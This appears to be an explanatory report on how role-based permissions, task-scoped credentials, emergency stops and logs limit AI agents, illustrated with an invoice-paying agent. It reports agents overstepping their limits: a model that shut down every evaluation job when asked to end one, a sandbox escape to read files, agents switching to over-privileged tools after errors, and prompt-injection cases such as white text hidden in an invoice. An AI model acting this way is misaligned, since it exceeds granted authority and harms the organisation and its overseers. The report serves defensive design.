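# Role-based permissions, emergency stops and transaction logs as controls on AI agents in organisations

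## The three controls and the agent they act on

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it choose and carry out actions with tools. It can look up an invoice, compare it with the order and pay it, whereas a chatbot can only explain why the invoice looks overdue. Organisations now give agents such work, and they commonly rely on three controls to keep it within limits. Role-based permissions limit the operations an agent can perform by assigning it a role, a named set of permissions that matches a job. An emergency stop, or kill switch, halts the agent's effects at once. A transaction log records each consequential action, who authorised it and what it changed.

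Organisations applied all three controls to employees and conventional programs long before agents existed. Financial and critical-infrastructure regulation also requires human approval for some actions and changes, which means they may not proceed until an authorised person explicitly approves them. A firm that uses an agent for such work needs to know how far the three controls can substitute for that person.

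*The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reported in August 2026 that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Some firms also seem to be growing more cautious about letting agents act unsupervised. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reported that in August, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said that they let certain changes to live systems through on automated checks alone, or would within a year. The figure was 75% in July, though such a steep drop in one month may partly reflect who happened to answer.

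The time agents spend working unattended varies enormously. In November 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) described an experiment in which 1,000 agents spent 28.7 hours on a formal mathematical proof with no researcher steering them. In ordinary use, sessions are very short on average and only the top 0.1% of agents run for more than an hour, according to *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch). But short runs can also go unwatched, and an agent that starts afresh several hundred times a day can do a great deal in runs of a minute or two.

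### The parts of an agent

A language model is a function that takes text, called its context, and returns text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the model this way and treats a single call to it as a limiting case in which no external action takes place.

The harness is the ordinary software that passes the model its context and turns its output into tool calls. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, gives the formula agent = model + harness and traces its popularity to a series of articles from early 2026 by an engineer writing for LangChain, which makes software for building agents. A tool is an operation that the harness offers to the model, such as fetching a purchase order or sending an email. The model receives a description of each tool and can request one by name. To use a tool on a protected system, the harness usually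 needs a credential, which is a key, password or token that lets a program use an account or service. The credential gives access to the systems where the agent's actions take effect. Most of these systems predate the agent and have their own rules.

Writers disagree about how much safety a harness provides. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four necessary conditions: a loop that alternates reasoning with action, an interface to tools, context management, and control mechanisms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes sandboxing, the isolation of a program from the machine and network around it, among the harness's duties. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, contradicts this, stating that a harness provides no isolation by itself and that any isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it.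 OpenAI's view is the safer assumption for a buyer, because "control mechanisms" can mean just a limit on the number of steps, and a product can meet the four-part definition while leaving the agent free to reach much of the company network.

### An agent that pays invoices

Take a manufacturer that receives 400 supplier invoices a day. Its agent matches each one to a purchase order and schedules payments of up to €10,000 each. Larger payments go to the accounts payable manager, who runs the department that pays suppliers. The finance director chose to deploy the agent and answers for the result.

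| System | What the agent does there | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice mailbox | Reads invoices; writes to suppliers with queries | Accounts payable manager |
| Purchasing system | Reads purchase orders and records of goods received | Head of purchasing |
| Supplier register | Reads suppliers' names and bank accounts | Supplier-data clerk |
| Accounting system | Records invoices; schedules payments and can cancel those it scheduled | Accounts payable manager |
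| Bank connection | Nothing directly; the accounting system sends the day's payments at 16:00 | Treasurer |
| Harness and credentials | Runs on the harness, which uses the credentials for it | IT engineer on duty |
| Log store | Nothing directly; the harness and the accounting system write entries about the agent's actions | Security manager, with the internal auditor as reader |

Conventional software could handle most of these invoices. OpenAI compares three ways of doing the same work. An employee checks the invoice against the order and the supplier's record, notices unusual details and decides whether to escalate. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice doesn't fit them. An agent can interpret the invoice and related correspondence, choose among its tools and continue when information is missing. The manufacturer wants the agent for awkward cases, such as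 an invoice with no order number or an order that arrived in two deliveries, where nobody has written down in advance what the agent should do.

### One payment, from output to commit point

At 10:12 an invoice for €8,240 arrives from a supplier of bearings. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from the developer of the Claude models, describes a common way to start the work. The agent is inactive most of the time. The arriving email adds an entry to a stored list, called the event inbox, and a background program picks up the entry and starts a run, which is one stretch of work from an event to the saving of its results. If the mailbox called the agent directly, two simultaneous events could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. The inbox can discard a repeated event, but a supplier who emails the same invoice twice may still create two events, so the accounting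 system needs its own check for duplicates.

The harness now assembles a context from the standing instructions, the text of the invoice and the descriptions of the tools. The model first outputs a request for the purchase order. The harness fetches it and adds it to the context, and the model outputs another request, for the record of goods received. After a few such rounds, the model outputs a short piece of structured text that contains the name of the payment tool, the supplier's number, the amount of €8,240 and today's date as the payment date.

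No money has moved yet, and if the harness crashed now, the text would have no effect. The part of the harness that *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) calls the action interface maps the model's output to an operation a computer can execute. Here, it turns the text into a call to the accounting system and attaches the credential, which never needs to appear in the model's context. The accounting system identifies the account behind the credential, checks whether that account may schedule a payment of this size, and adds a line to its payment queue at 10:13.

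The payment is now in the queue, and the agent or the accounts payable manager can remove it until 16:00. At 16:00 the accounting system sends the day's payments to the bank. After that, the manufacturer can ask for its money back but cannot retrieve it on its own. This is the commit point, the moment after which whoever started an action can no longer withdraw it.

The agent's other actions commit sooner. An emailed query to a supplier commits when it is sent. Reading can also commit, even though it alters no record, because OpenAI points out that a disclosure cannot always be undone and that a harness may send retrieved material to the company hosting the model. When the agent looks up a supplier's bank account, the commit point may therefore come seconds into the run, before the model has proposed any payment.

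OpenAI's "maximum completed effect" is a useful measure of this. It is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For one invoice, it is a payment of €10,000. For a day, it is 400 such payments, or €4 million, because the manufacturer capped each payment but forgot to cap the daily total.

### Why the controls can sit outside the model

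Only ordinary software sits between the model's output and the line in the payment queue, and an organisation can put a check anywhere in that software. The check works the same way whether the output came from a misread decimal point or from a sentence that a fraudster hid in the invoice. An instruction in the context, such as "never schedule more than €10,000", is by contrast more input to the model, so it makes the forbidden output less likely but does not block it. Martin and colleagues' 1,000 agents worked behind checks outside the model. A separate classifier examined every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) and every file edit before it ran, and each agent could connect to the outside only through a single gateway.

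The position of a check between the agent and the system it acts on affects which actions the check covers. A check in the harness covers calls made through the harness's tools, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), notes that some execution paths may escape checks at that level. Suppose the IT engineer also gives the invoice agent a tool for running shell commands, and the accounting credential is in a file on the same machine. A command could then reach the accounting system without going through the payment tool or its €10,000 limit. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, so the €10,000 limit belongs in the accounting system, where it applies to both routes.

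The disadvantage of that position is a lack of information. A payment request reaches the accounting system as a supplier, an amount and a date, so a request based on a forged invoice can have the same contents as one based on a genuine invoice.

### Authentication, authorisation, approval and audit

Authentication, authorisation, approval and audit are different things, though people who discuss these systems often use the words interchangeably. Authentication establishes who is acting, as when the accounting system recognises the invoice agent's credential. Authorisation determines what the agent's account may do. Here, it may schedule a payment but may not change a bank account in the supplier register. Approval is a person's consent to one action, as when the accounts payable manager looks at an invoice for €14,300 and releases it. Audit establishes afterwards what the agent did and under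 whose authority.

Zhou and Zhang divide authorisation more finely, into permissions, task grants and approvals. A permission is a rule that allows a named operation on a named resource. A task grant is the part of a person's or organisation's authority that the agent receives for one task, under stated conditions. An approval either permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. They also distinguish authorisation from the availability of a tool. The harness gives the invoice agent an email tool so that it can query suppliers. The agent could use the same tool to send the supplier register to a stranger, but having the tool does not authorise it to do so.

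Any one of the four can work while another fails. Someone who copies the agent's credential passes both authentication and authorisation, because the accounting system receives a valid key and a permitted amount. An approval can become outdated before the agent acts on it. Zhou and Zhang mention a queued message that becomes invalid because the contact changes or the approval is withdrawn before the message is sent. A payment scheduled for 16:00 has the same problem if the supplier's bank details change at noon. An audit record can be complete and accurate even when the payment it records went to a fraudster.

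The three controls do not cover all four of these words, because none of the controls includes an approval. Role-based permissions are a form of authorisation, and the transaction log serves audit. The emergency stop matches none of the four words, since it stops all payments rather than deciding on any particular one.

### When each control acts

The IT engineer sets permissions weeks before the bearings invoice arrives, and the accounting system checks them at every request before acting on it. They are the only one of the three controls that can prevent a single bad payment without anyone first noticing a problem.

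An emergency stop acts during a run or between runs, and it depends on a person or monitoring program noticing a problem. How much time they have depends on the commit point. The bearings payment, scheduled at 10:13, leaves five hours and 47 minutes to catch it before the commit point at 16:00, whereas a payment scheduled at 15:58 leaves only two minutes.

The harness and the accounting system write log entries within seconds of the action, but an entry has no effect until a person or program reads it. If a monitoring program reads the entries at noon, the payments are still in the queue and somebody can cancel them. By the time the internal auditor reads the log the next morning, the money has gone, and the log can only help to explain the loss and perhaps recover it.

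An agent's actions can still have effects after its run ends. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions halt running systems, Perez (2026) observes that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. If the engineer on duty halts the invoice agent at 15:00, it schedules no more payments, but those already in the queue still leave at 16:00 because the accounting system sends them and is still working normally. Withdrawing the agent's credentials, which OpenAI treats as a separate operation from stopping it, would not hold the payments back either. The engineer has an hour to reach the accounts payable manager or the treasurer.

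## How roles and delegated permissions bound an agent

The accounting system accepted the €8,240 bearings payment because the agent's account held a role that allows scheduling. Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to roles and assigns people or programs to those roles, and nobody gets a permission any other way. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, proposed it for companies and civilian agencies as an alternative to systems in which users pass access to one another as they see fit. They argued that such discretion makes little sense where the organisation owns the data and employees only work with it. In their example, a doctor may prescribe medicine but cannot pass that authority to a nurse. An agent needs the same restriction, since someone could otherwise persuade it by email to share its access.

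### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

In *Role-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) formalised the idea using four sets: users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S. The user assignment relation, UA ⊆ U × R, lists which users hold which roles, and the permission assignment relation, PA ⊆ P × R, lists which permissions each role includes. A user can hold several roles, and several roles can include the same permission. When an employee changes jobs, the administrator edits UA and leaves PA unchanged.

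A session is a stretch of use by one user, who activates some or all of their roles for it. The permissions available in session s are the union of those attached to its active roles:

permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r ∈ roles(s) }

Someone with two active roles can therefore do everything that either role allows. Permissions in this model only grant access, and separate constraints set any prohibitions. Sandhu and colleagues wrote about human users for simplicity but noted that the concept could extend to autonomous agents. For the invoice agent, the user is the agent's account and each run can be a session.

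*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) turned the model into a draft standard for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved a version in 2004. The standard requires a system with sessions to let a user activate several roles at once. Li, Byun and Bertino objected to this in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*. If each session has one role, a reviewer only has to read that role's list of permissions. When several roles can be active, the reviewer has to consider every combination a user could activate and can easily miss a dangerous one. Their argument seems even stronger for agents. A careful employee leaves a powerful role switched off until it's needed, but nobody is at the keyboard to do that for the invoice agent. One narrow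 role written for the agent is also easier to check than three existing ones.

A permission also limits an agent more precisely when it names an operation rather than access to a file or table. Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe a bank teller who records deposits and an accounting supervisor who corrects them. Both need the same read and write access to the same files, but each may run a different procedure. The invoice agent needs only to schedule payments. Permission to "schedule a payment" covers that, whereas permission to "write to the payments table" would also let it release payments and change their payees.

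### Hierarchies and separation of duty

In a role hierarchy, a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. This saves repetition but can combine powers unintentionally. Sandhu and colleagues describe a project supervisor who inherits from both programmer and test engineer, even though the organisation has declared those two roles mutually exclusive. A "finance administrator" role at the top of the manufacturer's hierarchy would have a similar flaw. An engineer who gave it to the invoice agent to clear up error messages would let the agent change a supplier's bank account and then pay into it.

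Separation of duty is meant to prevent this. Ferraiolo and colleagues define the static form as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles, n is at least 2, and no user may hold n or more roles from the set. If purchasing has four roles and n is 3, an employee may hold two of them but not three. The count includes inherited roles, so a rule against combining payment with supplier maintenance would also apply to the finance administrator.

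Dynamic separation of duty is looser, and the literature uses the term for two different rules. In the proposed standard, it limits the roles a user may activate in one session. A cashier who is also a cashier supervisor has to drop the cashier role, and so close the cash drawer, before acting as supervisor. Ferraiolo and Kuhn described a different rule in 1992, under which the same person may initiate some payments and authorise others, but may never authorise a payment he or she initiated. To enforce this, the system has to check the user's identity as well as the role.

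The 1992 rule works much better for an agent. The invoice agent starts a new session with every invoice, so a limit per session would let it schedule a payment in one session and release it in the next, two minutes later, while a limit per payment would prevent this.

Both forms assume that each person has only one user identifier, and agents easily break that assumption. Sandhu and colleagues warn that separation fails when one person has two identifiers, and an agent can amount to a second identifier for whoever directs it. If the supplier-data clerk could start an agent with payment permissions, the clerk could change a supplier's bank account under one identifier and have the agent pay into it under another. The system would record two users acting within their permissions. The constraint should therefore count a person and every agent acting on that person's authority as one party.

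### Where the check happens

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a system should authorise each tool call when the agent makes it, instead of relying on a broad credential from the start of the run. A component called a policy enforcement point allows or refuses the call. This applies complete mediation, an old principle of computer security that requires a check on every access.

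Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, prove a short theorem that such checks keep every effect of an agent's calls within its grant. They assume that each type of call comes with a description of everything it could do, and that every effect crosses an enforcement point which compares the description with the agent's grant. The result follows because the effect is in the description and the description is in the grant.

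The proof is easy, but its two assumptions are hard to satisfy. The accounting system might, for example, still import payments from a spreadsheet in a shared folder, as it did before the manufacturer had an agent. If the import skips the €10,000 check and the agent can write to the folder, the agent can bypass the limit. The description of a call can also be wrong. In some configurations, a call described as "record an invoice" might also cause the accounting system to schedule payment automatically. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that a wrong description breaks the guarantee without any warning, and they have not measured their model in a working deployment.

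### Rules about amount, time and counterparty

Holding a role doesn't have to be enough. Ferraiolo and Kuhn state their rule for transactions as

exec(s, t) ⇒ t ∈ TA(AR(s))

Here exec(s, t) means that user s can execute transaction t, AR(s) is the user's active role, and TA gives the transactions that role may perform. The one-way arrow means that a user must have a suitable role to execute the transaction, but may also have to meet other conditions.

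Attribute-based access control supplies those conditions through rules based on properties of the requester, the operation, the resource and the circumstances. For example, the invoice agent's role lets it schedule payments, and an attribute-based rule allows a particular payment if it is under €10,000 and the supplier's bank account hasn't changed in the past five working days. The rule also requires the time to be before 15:30, which leaves at least half an hour to catch a mistake.

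With roles alone, an administrator would already need 2,700 of them to cover every combination of 900 suppliers and three payment limits. Attribute-based rules alone are harder to audit. An auditor would have to work through every rule to find out whether the agent can ever change a bank account, but could check a role's permissions on a list. Employees often get by with a broad role and few rules because they bring some judgment about what is normal, whereas an agent may not notice that it has paid the same haulier five times in one morning.

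An agent could also get around a limit on single payments by splitting an invoice. If it can't pay €14,300 at once, it could pay €7,150 twice, and each payment would be allowed. The rule has to cap the total paid per invoice and per day, which would also supply the daily cap that the manufacturer failed to set. Sandhu and colleagues left control over sequences of operations out of their model. Thirty years later, Surapani and colleagues still list limits on accumulated effects among the main unresolved gaps in authorising agents.

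### Borrowed accounts and delegated authority

An organisation can let an agent use an employee's account or give the agent its own. Using an employee's account takes little setup and limits the agent to what the employee may do, but it also gives the agent every permission the employee has. If the invoice agent used the accounts payable manager's login, it could release the large payments that are supposed to wait for the manager. The log would show the manager's name beside every action, and withdrawing the credential would lock out the manager too.

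Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, conclude that an agent should have its own identity and act only under a delegation from a user. The system then checks each action against both the agent's identity and the authority it has inherited. OpenAI also advises keeping agents' identities separate from employees'. An organisation doesn't have to rewrite all its permissions to do this, since Ibrahim and Li would let an employee's assistant reuse the employee's existing rights to documents, within any bounds the delegation sets.

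An agent with its own account brings a different risk, which security engineers call the confused deputy. If the account is powerful and many people can give the agent work, a junior employee may get it to do something the employee could not do directly. The remedy is to allow only what everyone concerned allows:

effective authority = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task grant

A session has every permission granted by any of its roles (their union), so adding a role can expand its authority but not reduce it. Delegated authority is limited to the permissions that all the parties share (their intersection), so involving another party can't expand it and may narrow it.

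No user is signed in when the bearings invoice arrives, so the agent's authority comes from a standing delegation by the finance director, who deployed it. Suppose the director may schedule payments of up to €50,000 to any registered supplier, the agent may schedule up to €10,000, and the task grant covers one payment of up to €8,240 to the bearings supplier. The agent can do only what all three permit, which is to schedule that single payment. Its role also lets it email other suppliers, but the task grant doesn't, so it can't email them during this run.

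The grant must not take its terms from the invoice, or a fraudster who writes the invoice could also set the terms. Here the €8,240 comes from the purchase order and the payee from the supplier register. Wei and Xiong prove more generally that content an agent reads can influence which of the granted effects occur but cannot add new ones. This restriction makes the agent less flexible with invoices that have no order number, which are the ones the manufacturer wanted it to handle. Without an order number there is no basis for a payment grant, so the run can start only with permission to read records and send queries. Once the agent has found the probable order, a matching rule or a person has to issue a second grant before it can pay.

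### Exchanging a task token for a credential

OpenAI describes a sequence for implementing such a grant. For the bearings invoice, the program that starts the run would request a task token at 10:12 from the company's authorisation server, which issues credentials. The token is signed data that specifies the finance director's delegation, the agent, the run and the limits of the task, but it does not give access to the accounting system.

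When the model outputs the payment request, the harness sends the task token back to the server and requests a credential for that one step. The server checks that the token is still valid and that the request falls within the intersection. It then issues a credential that works only at the accounting system, for one payment of up to €8,240 to the bearings supplier, and for five minutes. The harness attaches the credential to the call. The accounting system verifies the signature and expiry time, compares the credential's limits with the request and applies its own rules.

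A thief who copied this credential could at most make a payment that the manufacturer already owes, whereas one who copied a permanent key to the agent's account could schedule payments until somebody revoked the key.

The weak point is what the credential can express. Many such systems use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to a service without sharing a password. An OAuth token carries a scope, which describes what the program may do. Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents stay fixed after issue, while an agent can come up with actions that nobody listed. Wei and Xiong describe how restrictions get lost when permission to send one summary to Alice becomes a credential for sending mail, and the mail service then checks only that the credential is valid. If the accounting system recognises only "may write payments", it can't enforce the €8,240 limit or restrict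 payments to the named supplier. Before a company pays for a token system, it should test whether such limits are enforced by presenting a narrow credential with a request that exceeds it.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

The invoice agent might hand part of its work to a sub-agent, for instance to find out why an order for bearings arrived in two deliveries. The sub-agent should have permission only to read that order and its delivery records. If it could also amend orders, the invoice agent, which can't, could bypass the limit on its own permissions by asking the sub-agent to increase the order to match an inflated invoice.

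Under Wei and Xiong's definition of narrowing, a delegated grant may contain only effects that are in the original, must keep all the original's obligations and restrictions, and may add others. Each grant in a chain of delegations therefore stays within the one before it, so the last agent stays within the first grant, provided an enforcement point verifies the credential at every step. The checks take little computing time. Wei and Xiong cite a technical report on cA2A, a system for delegation between agents, in which checking 5,400 generated chains took about 0.22 milliseconds per step.

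However, narrowing each grant doesn't protect a shared budget. If €12,000 remains under the daily cap and two sub-agents each request €8,000 at the same moment, both requests are checked against the full €12,000 and approved, for a total of €16,000. To prevent this, the accounting system has to check the balance and reserve the amount in one indivisible step, so that the second request is checked against the remaining €4,000.

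### The invoice agent's permissions

The manufacturer could put these pieces together with four roles.

| Role | Holder | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice processor | Invoice agent | Read invoices, orders, delivery records and supplier records; write to suppliers; record invoices; schedule payments; cancel payments it scheduled |
| Payment releaser | Accounts payable manager | Release held payments; cancel any queued payment |
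| Supplier maintainer | Supplier-data clerk | Read and change supplier records, including bank accounts |
| Head of finance | Finance director | Everything an invoice processor may do, by inheritance; delegate those permissions to the agent |

A static constraint with n = 2 covers the first three roles, so no party may hold more than one of them. The finance director and the agent count as one party, and together they have only the invoice processor's permissions, so neither can change a bank account or release a held payment. Some financial rules require a second person's approval in any case.

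The attribute-based rules hold any payment above €10,000, any payment to a supplier whose bank account changed in the past five working days, and any payment that would take the day's total above €900,000. The accounting system adds up all payments against the same invoice before it applies the €10,000 limit. Three requests from one day show how the roles, rules and grants interact.

| Request | Role | Attribute-based rules | Task grant | Decision |
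|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:13: schedule €8,240 to the bearings supplier | Allows scheduling | All satisfied | One payment of up to €8,240 to this supplier | Allow |
| 11:05: change a packaging supplier's bank account, as an emailed letter asks | No such permission | Not needed | Not needed | Refuse |
| 13:20: schedule €9,600 to a haulier whose bank account the clerk changed at noon | Allows scheduling | Bank account changed too recently | One payment of up to €9,600 to this supplier | Hold for the accounts payable manager |

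The packaging supplier's letter may be genuine, so the agent can forward it to the clerk, who should ring the supplier on a number already in the register. If the clerk instead copies the new account from whatever the agent forwards, the agent has in effect changed the bank details, and their roles are not separate in practice.

The haulier's payment would have gone through if the role and the €10,000 limit had been the only checks. Since a supplier's details can also change while a payment is in the queue, the accounting system should apply the rules again just before it sends the day's payments to the bank.

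### Standards in late 2026

Standards for tokens and for connections to tools are fairly mature, but work on delegating authority to agents is still at the draft and consultation stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) outlines a possible NIST project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply to agents. The candidate standards include OAuth, OpenID Connect (for login) and Next Generation Access Control (for attribute-based rules). The paper mostly poses questions, such as how to establish least privilege, meaning only the permissions the work needs, for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. The project's initial scope leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not cover a supplier's agent that writes to the manufacturer's invoice mailbox.

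The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's (2026) *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk listed for November. The project page from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper had "AI". In November the page still listed the project as soliciting comments, with feedback now reviewed on a rolling basis.

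NIST has meanwhile published guidance in smaller pieces. In August, a NIST post based on the comments described many of the weaknesses in agents' identity and authorisation as problems that have troubled identity systems for decades. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse in September, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which proposes using OAuth and related standards with agents, was at its third revision when OpenAI cited it in August. It was then an individual draft, not a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth.

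The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for agents to discover and call tools. It requires OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft when Booth and colleagues wrote. Ibrahim and Li note that version 2.1 improves the protection of token exchange but does not change delegation or scope. Wei and Xiong cite a May 2026 measurement of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, about 41% of which offered tools with no authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. A manufacturer that connects its agent to the accounting system through such a server should make sure the system accepts no payments from the server without a valid credential.

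## Why a permitted action can still be outside the task

Suppose the manufacturer's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and the vendor emails a €1,900 renewal notice to the invoice mailbox. The vendor is a registered supplier, its bank account hasn't changed and the amount is far below €10,000. The invoice agent needs signed delivery notes for some of its work, so it schedules the payment to keep processing invoices. Its role and the attribute-based rules both allow this.

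OpenAI uses the example of a subscription renewal to distinguish a permitted payment from an authorised one. Renewing the subscription means entering a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would ask someone first and conventional software would stop, but an agent may infer that renewing helps with its task and go ahead.

A task grant based on a purchase order would block this payment, since the notice has no matching order. It might not block an email. The agent is allowed to write to suppliers, and a reply such as "yes, please renew for another year" could commit the manufacturer before any money moves. That reply would pass the mail system's checks on sender and recipient, since both are permitted.

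### Roles broader than the task

Administrators usually write a role for a person or program whose work they can predict. Conventional software rarely uses permissions it doesn't need, because none of its code was written to use them. An agent chooses its own steps, so it might use any permission in its role, including ones the task doesn't need.

Wei and Xiong point out that least privilege assumes somebody knows which permissions a task needs, but an agent's needs depend on a plan it hasn't chosen yet. An agent asked to draft a report could work from approved records on the company's own machines, or it could send the same records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that fit the second plan exactly are still too broad, because the first plan would have done the job without disclosing the records.

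Excess permissions were common before agents arrived. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. They also describe a programmer who connects an agent to GitHub, a site for storing code, with an older type of access token. Summarising one project's open issues takes two read-only tools, but the token supplies about 40, including 16 that can write, all usable in every project the programmer can access. A narrower token would suit this task but not the next one, repairing some code, so the programmer has an ongoing reason to keep the broad one.

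An agent with broad permissions can go well beyond its task without doing anything the system forbids. According to an unsigned wiki page, *claude mythos preview*, someone asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job and warned it to be careful, but it took down every evaluation job on the system. The account is second-hand, so its details need some caution, but the invoice agent could easily make the same kind of mistake. It is allowed to cancel payments it has scheduled. If the accounts payable manager asked it to cancel one duplicate, it could cancel every payment in the day's queue, and the accounting system would accept every cancellation. A limit of three cancellations per run would contain that mistake.

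### How often agents choose the more powerful tool

Spare permissions matter more because agents sometimes use them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven models on 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three narrow tools and three powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. In one scenario, the agent had to change an employee's manager. A narrow tool did this through the normal personnel system, while a powerful one wrote directly to the database and skipped validation. The researchers made the narrow tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection, and counted a violation whenever an agent used a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones.

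Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did it in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made this much more common. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after one narrow tool failed and in 35 after two failed.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from choosing more privileges than a task needs. On one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, such training cut a measure of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7% but raised over-privileged choices from 50.4% to 60.7%. A model can make an over-privileged choice while carrying out a harmless request, such as changing an employee's manager.

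In October, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". On Qwen3.5-397B, the labels cut the violation rate from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels in the same format that gave a tool's response time instead did not lower the rate on any of the eight models, so the effect came from the information about privilege.

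The follow-up also showed how much the original measure misses. If an agent tried each narrow tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful tool, the measure did not count a violation, even though a second call to any narrow tool would have worked. The first three columns of results below come from runs without labels or extra instructions.

| Model | Powerful tool before trying every narrow one | Powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool | Finished without one, given labels and an instruction |
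|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Kimi looks fairly restrained in the first column but not at all restrained in the second. On most models, labels alone mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. They worked better alongside an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and to retry before escalating. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated but also rarely finished, because it usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A finance department would probably prefer an unfinished task to an agent that switches to a more powerful tool. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as a low-effort addition to enforcement, not a replacement for it.

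*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, produced much higher rates. It tested agents that work from "skills", which are written guides to a kind of task, its scope and its usual tools. Ten models had to choose a skill for 600 requests, and then choose tools within an assigned skill for another 1,543. GPT-5.5 failed on 51.2% of requests in the first test and 62.5% in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was very cautious in the other benchmark, failed on 40.3% and 56.8%.

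Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. In its second test, FORTIS counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privilege, so one unnecessary read-only tool is enough to fail. Empty answers also count as failures, and account for 14.6 percentage points of GPT-5.5's 62.5% failure rate. The overall rates therefore mix untidy choices with dangerous ones. Failures reached 92% where a broader skill or tool looked faster or simpler than a series of narrow steps, which is a more useful result than the overall rates.

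Most of the models in these studies already have successors, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a model bought in December 2026 would behave. But the studies' conditions are easy to recreate. The manufacturer's IT engineer could make the payment tool time out in a test system and watch what the agent tries next.

### Credentials within reach

A role limits what one account can do, but an agent may find the credential for another account. If the treasurer's key is in a configuration file on the same machine and the agent can run shell commands, a few failed payments may be enough to make it search for other credentials. The bank connection would then receive a valid key and process the payment.

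Anthropic reported a similar incident in which Claude Mythos 5.1, while being tested by an outside partner, exploited a weakness in its sandbox to read files beyond it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the next version, Mythos 5.2, shows less of this behaviour. This also matters to ordinary customers because *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the more widely available Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with added safeguards.

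Overreach seems to be rare in normal use. Anthropic reported some overreaching actions by Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs), and judged that they were aimed at finishing the user's task.

That motive won't reassure the treasurer much. If the invoice agent produced six outputs for each of 400 invoices a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean one such action about every four days. The real rate could be far lower, but moving the treasurer's key to a machine the agent can't reach would take very little time or money.

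### Instructions hidden in documents

An agent can become a confused deputy through prompt injection, even for someone who has no account and no permission to give it work. For example, a model receives its standing instructions and the text of an invoice in the same context, and it may follow a sentence in the invoice as if the finance director had written it.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case on GitHub in which an instruction planted in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them. The user's access token permitted every step. Something similar could happen to the manufacturer if a registered supplier adds a line of white text to an invoice, asking for a list of rival suppliers' prices "for reconciliation". The agent is allowed to read purchase orders and write to that supplier, so its permissions would not prevent it from sending the prices.

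Filters can catch some of these sentences, but Wei and Xiong cite work arguing that agents may always fall for some injections. They want authorisation to depend on where information came from, known as its provenance. Zhou and Zhang explain that a retrieved document can supply facts and a trusted directory can supply evidence of who the right recipient is, but neither can approve a further disclosure just by entering the agent's context.

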